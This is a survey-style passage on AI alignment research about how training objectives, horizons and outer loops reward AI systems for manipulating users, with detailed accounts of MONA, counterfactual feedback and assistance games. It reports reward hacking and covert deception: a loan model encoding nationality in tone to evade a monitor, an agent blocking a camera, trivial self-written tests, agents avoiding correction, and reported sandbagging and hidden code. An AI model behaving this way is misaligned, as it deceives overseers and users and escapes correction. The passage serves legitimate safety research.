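The best policy by the standard of Derek's initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then rates every step at −10. The objective doesn't reward changing his preferences, which change only as a side effect of living the life he once wanted. A system can therefore influence people badly even after its designers remove every direct reward for influence.

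### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, *r_t*(θ) is the reward for step *t* under cognitive state θ, and each objective maximises the expected value of its formula.

| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$ | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob |
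| Final reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_H)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_0)$ | Ignoring later preferences should remove any reason to change them | Locks in a converted Bob and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,r_t(\theta)$ | The selves a person would have become without the system should judge | Pushes Derek into poetry |
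| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta_t)$, using only policies with no influence | Rules influence out directly | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | $r_t(\theta_t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to profit from influence | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_t(\theta^*)$ | One cognitive state, θ*, is the right judge | Someone has to choose θ*, and choosing ambitious Derek still makes him a poet |
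| ParetoUD | An efficient policy with $EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every θ | No self should end up worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Inaction is a good result for Bob and Derek, but Diana's example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's and a different story. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the rewards and how they change can't distinguish the two cases, so if it recommends inaction for Bob, it must also recommend it for Diana.

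This is the strongest argument in the paper, because it applies to any formula of this kind, not only the eight in the table. One could object that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that designers should add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect all the morally relevant facts in practice, least of all as ratings. The argument therefore leaves open whether Bob's and Diana's cases have right answers, but if they do, designers couldn't find them from ratings alone.

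### Ordinary RLHF and the final self

Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback is close to the final-reward objective. They treat each token of a reply as a step that can change how the annotator sees the reply. The annotator compares the reply with the alternative only after reading to the end, so the reward model learns the judgement they hold after any such changes. On this view, flattering the annotator, sounding authoritative and hiding information are all ways to put the annotator in a state where they approve of the reply.

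This classification depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks like the myopic objective, because each reply earns only its own score. Adding up the thumbs-up a user gives after each turn would resemble real-time reward, and a single rating at the end of a conversation would resemble final reward. All these comparisons assume, among other things, that the system can tell what state a person is in. Otherwise the reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many states, in proportions nobody chose.

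The comparison with final reward also relies on a very broad definition of a cognitive state. An annotator who is fooled by a clean-looking log with a hidden error has acquired a false belief, which can count as a new cognitive state in Carroll and colleagues' model even though the annotator's standards haven't changed. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they leave that choice to whoever uses their model. Their comparison explains why RLHF rewards winning the annotator's approval by any means, but it gives no reason to think RLHF rewards lasting changes in what people value.

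### Asking people before and after

Philosophers and economists had already encountered the problem with relying on a person's final preferences in debates about nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any, for example by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would, on informed reflection, judge themselves better off afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) tests this proposal with a person who prefers a life without children. A government nudges this person into adopting a child, they come to love the child, and they are then glad of the nudge. The nudge passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, even though it led the person towards a goal they didn't have and changed their goals in the process.

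An obvious fix is to ask people both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew argues that this also fails, and proposes that people answer from a wider point of view that gives some weight to their values at other times. ParetoUD applies the before-and-after idea to whole AI policies. A policy must be at least as good as inaction, as judged by every self the person could become. Among the policies that pass, the system picks an efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others.

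The rule does permit some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor could become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career. Inaction always passes the rule's first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the efficiency condition. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is therefore not quite right to object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make the rule trivial. Its prediction that the rule would often recommend inaction in real situations is more plausible, and Carroll and colleagues expect the same in many domains.

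The rule is so strict partly because it gives a veto to every version of a person that some policy could produce, including versions that only manipulation could produce. In the meal-kit example, if the woman learned to despise caution, she might prefer no review to an honest one. That possible objection would block the honest review even if the chatbot never taught her this.

The rule may also permit too much. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) argues that people exercise "formative autonomy" when they settle a hard choice by deciding what to value or what kind of person to be. Someone nudged into a career in law may drift into it without making that decision. The same could happen to Taylor, even though every later self would approve of the result.

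### Weighing earlier and later selves

In some everyday cases, most people have firm views about whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media but knows they will want thirty once they log on. We tend to side with the earlier self here because the new preference is brief and arises only in that situation. We are less sure about someone who becomes a parent, since that change is deep and lasting. A rule that always binds people to their earlier plans would give too much power to what Pettigrew calls the "dead hand of the past". His objection applies equally to judging an AI system by a user's initial preferences.

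Some philosophers look for a true self behind the changing preferences, which would serve as the privileged judge in the table. In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković defend the idea for people who are committed to a healthier life but too sluggish to go for a run. They respond to economists who object that true preferences don't exist, that outsiders can't know them, or that they carry no special moral weight. The second objection is the most serious for a chatbot, because it would have to distinguish Diana, who may really want to exercise, from someone who simply prefers the sofa.

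Another approach is to ask which preferences a person would prefer to have. Some people have views about influence itself. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI systems that advance a position and try to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. A DR-MDP can't represent such views directly, because its reward functions score actions and outcomes, not the change from one reward function to another. But Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. After his conversion, for example, Bob is probably glad to be someone who sees through official stories.

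Pettigrew proposes deciding by a weighted average of the preferences of the person's past, present and future selves, counting only the future selves that would exist under each option. Suppose original Bob gets a share *w* of the weight and converted Bob gets the rest. After the first step, showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*) per step. Leaving him alone is worth 10, because then only original Bob exists. The average favours conversion whenever *w* is below 45%, so the result depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues see the proposal as a significant step forward but note that it doesn't say how to choose the weights in practice. Another problem arises when an AI system makes the choice, because by converting Bob the system creates a second judge who approves of what it did.

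### Telling teaching from manipulation

If we can't use preferences to decide which changes are legitimate, we might look at how the changes come about. Carroll and colleagues (2023) single out covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone facing open persuasion usually knows what the other person is trying to do and can resist, but covert influence takes away that chance. Covertness is hard to measure because people may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes.

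Covertness doesn't clearly distinguish the two replies in the meal-kit example either. The lesson about timid founders is stated openly. The woman doesn't know that training made such lessons more common because they raise later ratings, but ratings could have made honest reviews more common in the same way. The replies differ more in the reasons they give her. She can check the delivery cost herself, whereas the claim that careful founders never launch is false and makes her less willing to check anything.

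*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but should not be the target of alignment in their own right. On this account, if approval rises for a bad reason, the increase is poor evidence that the system has served someone well, even if the approval is sincere.

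Kanwal and Tran turn part of this idea into constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve a person's well-being. The system should not set the person's immediate wants against their deeper values, and at the end, the person should endorse the whole course of events. The system should limit how much and how quickly their preferences change, and it should not add to the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

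Only the constraint on factual errors clearly distinguishes the two meal-kit replies. The woman might eventually endorse either reply, and both could shift her preferences by a similar amount, but the honest review corrects a mistaken belief and the lesson adds one. However, Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to facts, not to moral disagreements, so a chatbot could satisfy it and still make her value boldness over solvency by praising bold people, without making any false claims.

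Their limit on how far preferences move also has a technical weakness. It restricts

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between a person's average preferences under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. A policy that pushed people hard in one of two opposite directions at random could leave the average where it was, much as the agent in the chess example reversed its goal without changing the odds. The DR-MDP definition of influence avoids this problem, because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences of cognitive states.

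Kanwal and Tran leave open how large each limit should be and which baseline to use. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor rather than with no intervention, and concede that no intervention is the wrong baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Anyone applying the constraints still has to make these moral choices.

Developers also have to work out what caused a change before they can apply any such standard. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral judgements shifted over time and suggests handling the shifts differently depending on their cause. If someone has thought further and reached a settled view, training could give more weight to their recent answers. If their answers merely fluctuate, training should treat the variation as noise. If the chatbot in training has been talking to the person all along, it may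 have caused the change itself, and its influence can look just like a settled change of mind in the ratings.

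## Does training for the short term remove the incentive?

A developer who can't say which changes in a person are legitimate could instead keep training from rewarding any of them, by giving replies no credit for later ratings. Reinforcement learning usually gives such credit through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *k* steps later by γ^*k*. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so each action gets credit only for its own reward.

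In the meal-kit example, suppose each reply is scored on its own rating plus γ times the next one. The lesson about timid founders scores 0.70 + 0.90γ and the polished praise scores 0.75 + 0.75γ, so the lesson scores higher when γ exceeds one third. Myopic training therefore removes the gain from changing the woman's standards but still rewards misleading her.

Removing an incentive also differs from forbidding the behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a system with no incentive to change people may still do so by accident. They often prefer such a system to one rewarded for keeping people as they are, which would have an incentive to prevent even changes that result from good arguments.

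### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had given conflicting advice about how long training horizons should be. Some recommended short horizons to prevent influence, while others described influence that is rewarded within a single step or that a longer horizon would discourage. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system with a three-step horizon can't carry out a five-step plan during training. It also gives influence more time to produce a net gain in reward. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories, for example, takes one step but produces a net gain only over three or more.

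Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second effect for a person with two possible states, original and influenced. The system can move the person permanently into the influenced state, and it adds up the approval the person gives at each step. Let *r̄*_new be the long-run average approval that some policy can earn from the influenced person, and *r̄*_old the best average it can earn without ever influencing them. If *r̄*_new is higher, then every best policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough. The change has a limited cost *C*, while its benefit grows with the number of steps *H* that follow, so it pays roughly when

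$$H\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r_{\text{old}})>C$$

A change that loses 200 points and then gains 2 points a step makes up the loss after about 100 steps. The theorem gives no incentive to influence someone who would be no easier to please afterward. It also assumes that people never change back, but a real system might have to keep giving up points to maintain its influence.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can reveal the harm that influence does. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with clickbait, which wins more approval at first but leaves readers disillusioned. The approval for each article might be as follows, using invented numbers.

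| | Trusting reader | Disillusioned reader |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary article | 10 | 3 |
| Clickbait | 12 | 4 |

A myopic recommender always shows clickbait, because clickbait earns 12 points rather than 10 before the reader is disillusioned, and 4 rather than 3 afterwards. If one piece of clickbait disillusions the reader for good, this earns 48 points over ten visits, while ordinary articles would have earned 100. A recommender that plans two visits ahead compares showing clickbait twice (16 points) with showing an ordinary article and then clickbait (22 points), so it shows the ordinary article. If it makes a new plan at every visit, it postpones the clickbait each time and never shows it. In this example, only the myopic recommender manipulates the reader. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

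A developer therefore can't remove every incentive for influence just by choosing the right horizon. Training for a short horizon leaves out the harm that clickbait does to later ratings, and training for a long one rewards converting Bob.

### Longer horizons with real users

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on approval of the next reply hides harms that appear weeks later, such as regret or dependence. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. They acknowledge that this is difficult because delayed feedback is sparse and noisy, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

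Their proposal also depends on what developers measure. For example, measuring regret might not reveal the lesson about timid founders, since the woman may have learned to see losses as something bold founders must accept.

Slingshot AI, which runs a mental health chatbot called Ash, has already trained on users' longer-term behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts how users will behave after each reply, from their next message to whether they return within days. The reward combined 26 of these predictions, including whether users would gain an insight, agree with the chatbot or come back. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users per version, the new chatbot raised next-day retention by 2.15 percentage points and seven-day retention by 2.60. Users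 also expressed more insight and agreed with the chatbot more.

In simulated conversations, rewarding user agreement alone produced about 95% of the combined reward's predicted gain in retention, while rewarding only the predictions that users would return produced about half. Zhu and colleagues trust these simulations to rank rewards but not to measure the size of their effects. The ranking still suggests that a system can pursue a long-term goal such as retention by being agreeable in the short term. If so, a longer horizon would not reveal any drawback to being agreeable. The team combined several signals partly to prevent that strategy. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more also report larger improvements in depression, but they did not measure symptoms in the live test.

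Longer horizons don't stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four replies per conversation. The reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate test, MindEval, improved and then fell. The chatbot learned some of the same tricks as it had when it was scored on single replies, such as stacking several questions in one reply.

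### How an outer loop restores the long view

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is myopic. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but a learner would not come to follow it, even with unlimited capacity and training. A seemingly harmless change to the training procedure can reveal the incentive. They built two "unit tests", named after the small checks programmers run on one piece of code, to detect when this happens.

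In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, while constant defection earns −0.5. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure here. Cooperating is like giving up a thumbs-up now to make a user easier to please later.

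In the other test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it easier to predict. That guess adds about 0.25 to the model's average squared error now but can reduce its error later.

Simple myopic learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though each copy still trained myopically. A copy that happened to cooperate had a higher reward at the next replacement, so the process kept and duplicated it.

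Some learners failed even when the outer loop covered only one step. A copy that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. With γ set to 0, Q-learning still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender trained only to predict the next click. They designed the simulation so that showing an article at the top made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Adding an outer loop that selected for accuracy made predictions improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop changed users more than equally accurate ones trained without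 it. The result shows that selection can increase a recommender's influence on users, but not that real news feeds have such influence.

A company runs a similar outer loop if it trains several versions of a chatbot and releases the one that brings the most users back. For example, users were more likely to return daily to the candidate update that OpenAI staff called HH. If one version happens to make people more dependent during a two-week test, its return rate will rise, and the company may choose it even though training never gave any reply credit for a later rating. The same can happen when developers adjust the weights in a reward until retention improves.

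Repeated retraining creates this selection only if the company also chooses between versions based on their later results. Even then, selection is weak in any one release, because picking the best of 16 versions provides at most four bits of information, far less than training can extract from millions of ratings. The effect can add up over many releases.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that each learner collects any reward the previous one set up. A chatbot company could do something similar by sending each user to a different version every day. Swapping brought failures close to the level of simple learners in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up with a small population. It did not work in the news simulation.

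### Foresight without later reward

Another approach is to have someone predict how disillusioned readers will become with clickbait and lower its score immediately. The recommender would then avoid clickbait without getting credit for anything readers do later. In the invented example, clickbait leads by only 2 points, so a forecast of more than 2 points of harm would be enough.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action *a_i* in state *s_i* to maximise its reward plus all later rewards:

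$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma\,r(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})+\gamma^2 r(s_{i+2},a_{i+2})+\cdots\big]$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to take the first steps in a long plan, but only if the overseer recognises them as useful.

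MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward only by combining two or more steps. Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion for causal influence diagrams to show that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to use each action to control every later state and reward. MONA limits this incentive to the current state and its two rewards.

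They compared the methods in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The developers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have room to improve it.

In the second, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

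The third was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push in only one box, so a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Wrote correct but trivial tests, then poor code that passed them | Earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests |
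| Loans | Hid nationality in the summary and used it to decide | Scored about as well as possible without nationality |
| Camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes | Pushed in one box |

In the coding and loan environments, both methods used identical rewards and differed only in which actions they credited. Ordinary training reinforced writing easy tests because they raised the reward for the code that came next. MONA rewarded writing tests only with the judge's score, so making them easy brought no benefit.

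The loan model covertly encoded applicants' nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary was fairly positive for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. For an otherwise identical English teacher, the summary described the same margin as extremely low and cast doubt on her prospects. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, but MONA's did not.

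These are good tests of the mechanism because they isolate credit assignment. But the researchers built a multi-step cheat that increased reward into each environment, and the two environments with language models had only two steps. None involved a person whose standards could change.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging how good a plan looks rather than whether it later worked. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which a frozen copy of the loan model finished each task and the result served as the approval. The model being trained learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, the frozen copy picked up the signal, and the cheating returned. In the extreme case, where the overseer watches the whole task and passes the final reward back as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

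This limits how far developers can combine MONA with proposals to train on long-term well-being. If a user reports a month later that a conversation helped, that report depends on what the conversation did to the user. Having an adviser predict the effect beforehand avoids this problem, but the adviser may predict badly.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider letting the overseer consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning the cheat. The overseer would then approve the summary without understanding why it would succeed.

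In practice, developers would probably train a model to supply the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the camera environment. In the original team's released data, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and cheated 91.5% of the time, while the agent trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

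That result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at almost everything has few chances to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most set-ups once. Longer training could have produced either competence or cheating. Heath also argues that a learned overseer brings back the original problem, since it is another imperfect model that an agent can exploit.

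### What short-sighted training gives up

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as an expert if the overseer's approval of each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. Real overseers lack this foresight, and they fail to recognize some good plans as well as some bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, because no human overseer would have approved of it in advance.

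Recent work suggests that training for the short term could make AI agents much less capable at long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains from multi-turn training come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than from consistently better single actions. Myopic training may miss many of these gains, although an overseer who sees an error can still reward a sensible attempt to fix it.

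Short horizons can also make training easier. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) compares rewarding a long piece of writing as a whole with rewarding it segment by segment. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training on the overall score collapsed around step 80. Training on segments remained stable and took 4.4 hours instead of more than 5.6. The disadvantage of myopia may therefore be small when an evaluator can judge a passage well without knowing how the whole work turns out.

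Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In the camera environment, longer horizons usually improved performance but made cheating more likely. When the overseer's forecasts were noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could probably still notice and correct reward hacking. That judgement looks less certain now that models have reportedly hidden code from evaluators and deliberately submitted worse answers to avoid suspicion.

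### Persuasion within one step

Under MONA, an overseer doesn't have to recognise a multi-step scheme, because the agent gets no reward for setting one up. The overseer only has to judge single actions, which is usually easier. But the agent is still rewarded for a single action that wins undeserved approval by itself. In the coding environment, for instance, the model could write code that looks up the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve sycophancy, and under their theorem the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

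For chatbots that answer one request at a time, standard RLHF already provides most of MONA's protection because it scores each reply separately. MONA would matter more for a chatbot trained on whole conversations or on what returning users do later.

The remaining protection depends on the size of each step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If a whole conversation counts as one step, a chatbot can gain by changing the user before it ends. In the experiments on sycophantic advice, eight turns were enough to change people's views of a quarrel.

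Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to help its overseer by explaining why an action is a good idea, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. For example, a chatbot that praised the meal-kit plan could also confidently explain how encouragement helps new founders succeed, and a reviewer who had never run a business might approve of the praise because of that explanation.

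## Can a model be trained on feedback it cannot influence?

A short horizon keeps later ratings from rewarding earlier replies, but it also keeps the model from learning about later consequences. Several other designs let the model plan ahead while trying to prevent its actions from changing the feedback that counts towards its reward.

Everitt and colleagues worked out what ideal agents of this kind would do in their gridworld of rocks and diamonds. The settings reward rocks instead of diamonds until the user corrects them or the agent flips them itself. In the table, Θ_*t* is the reward function in use at step *t*, Θ_* is the one the designers intend, and Θ̃_*t* is the one that would have been in use if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

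| Design | How an agent at step *k* scores a later step *t* | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ | Sets both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward, allowing for later changes | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes | $R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |
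| Direct learning | $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$ | Visits the user to learn what counts, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual feedback | $R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$ | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

### Judging the future by today's reward

An agent that optimises its current reward function uses that function to score every future state, so it gains nothing directly from making its future reward function more generous. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea of such an agent to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

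Tomorrow's function will still choose tomorrow's actions, however. An agent that allows for this when it plans has a reason to keep its function as it is:

$$A_1\rightarrow\Theta_2\rightarrow A_2\rightarrow S_3\rightarrow R(S_3;\Theta_1)$$

In the grid, such an agent avoids the user because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. A chatbot built this way could have a reason to resist retraining.

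The other version plans as if its current reward function would also determine all its later actions, which removes the path through Θ₂. This agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction. It ends up collecting diamonds because the user happens to stand on the shortest route to the rocks. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) had already described both kinds of agent and warned that this second kind may damage itself. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it.

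Both versions require the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That is plausible for a file on a computer but not for a person's standards. If the woman with the meal kits learns to despise caution, she may launch her business without checking the costs, whatever the chatbot does next.

Setting that problem aside, suppose the chatbot judged all five of its replies by the standards she has today. The lesson about timid founders would then lose its advantage, and the polished praise would score highest. The chatbot would no longer gain by changing her, but it could still gain by exploiting the errors she already makes.

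*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea into a training method. When an agent receives a reward that its own reward model didn't predict, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, only one of which learns from the new experience. The agent then scores both copies using its current estimates of reward, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If each score is always within ε of the true value, the two errors add up to at most 2ε, so the method rejects any experience that would lower the true value by more than that.

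The team tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a flaw that ordinary agents learned to exploit. Agents trained with the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But in five of the seven tasks, agents that kept their initial reward model frozen also did about as well. The method also needs some early experience without cheating. In the one gridworld where the team removed this experience, the method did no better than ordinary training.

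Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds started with the right reward and added a switch that made rocks worth 10 points. In the original grid, where the initial settings are wrong, the same test could reject what the agent learns from the user's correction. They acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. They did not test language models. A reward model fitted to human ratings may favour flattery from the start, and the test would then let more flattery through.

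### Learning what the person wants

Direct learning treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and feedback as evidence about it. Feedback affects the agent's reward only by helping it choose later actions, so the agent can't gain by extracting a thumbs-up that carries no information. It still has a reason to make feedback more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that even this can go wrong, since an agent might interrogate its user forcefully.

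The agent also needs a rule for how feedback depends on what people want. It can't learn this rule from its data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. Suppose a chatbot initially assigns equal probability to the woman wanting a sound business and wanting reassurance, and she then gives the polished praise a thumbs-up. The table shows the effect of two rules, using invented numbers.

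| Rule about her ratings | Chance of a thumbs-up if she wants a sound business | Chance if she wants reassurance | Resulting probability that she wants reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She notices every flaw | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| She often misses a missing cost | 75% | 90% | 55% |

With the first rule, the chatbot treats her oversight as strong evidence that she wants praise. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such a rule doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. For example, her thumbs-ups after the lesson about timid founders partly reflect that lesson, and a chatbot whose rule ignored this would misread them. A poor rule can also lead an agent to dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

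The best-known form of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game in which a human and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal θ, which only the human knows at first. Together they try to maximise

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^{H}_t,a^{R}_t;\theta)\Big]$$

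where *s_t* is the state of the game, and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the human's and the assistant's actions. The assistant has to infer the goal from what the human does.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in a building game based on Minecraft. The player could see the house plan but the assistant could not, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earned a point and each incorrect one lost a point. The assistant learned to predict the house plan and the player's next moves, and used these predictions to plan ahead. It trained with a simulated player based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

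The trained assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the simulated player placed or broke from 245 to 179. An assistant that had learned by imitating an expert helper built about 3% and saved the player almost no work. Real players rated the trained assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitating one's 1.7, and a human expert's 4.0. When a player broke a block or two of a wall that was too high, the trained assistant removed the rest, so it was using the player's actions as evidence about the plan.

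The assistant had no reason to seek the player's approval because the training program had the plan and counted the blocks itself. Nobody has such a plan for most of what people ask chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues sketched a version for language models but did not build it. One language model would play a person with a written task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the task was complete. For coding, hidden tests could be used instead of the judge.

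Fooling the simulated person would then earn no reward, but the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. The written task would also have to specify what the person needs. If it specified only that a woman wants a review of her business plan, a judge might accept the polished praise.

Finding good policies for assistance games is also hard. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The algorithms choose the human's policy as well as the assistant's, so the guarantee doesn't cover users who choose their own policies.

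### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues introduce counterfactual feedback with a thought experiment. Suppose someone tells a new agent to maximise a reward described in an envelope. If the description was already in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If someone is going to write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own first. The instruction could instead be to maximise the reward that someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but it couldn't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

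To apply this to any learning process, the designers choose a default policy π₀. In each possible world μ, they take the histories *h* that the default would have produced and the reward functions that people's feedback would then have supported:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

The agent's own policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

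Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the grid where an agent asks its parents about a career. Under their default policy, the agent walked straight to the mother. The counterfactual agent earned the best possible true reward in all three of the cases described earlier. When the mother's answer was certain, it went straight to the right object because it already knew what she would have said. When her answer was uncertain, it asked her, even though the father could have answered sooner. The test somewhat favours the counterfactual agent, because the researchers used that agent's own learning process to define true reward. If the default policy had visited the father, his answer would have determined the true reward instead.

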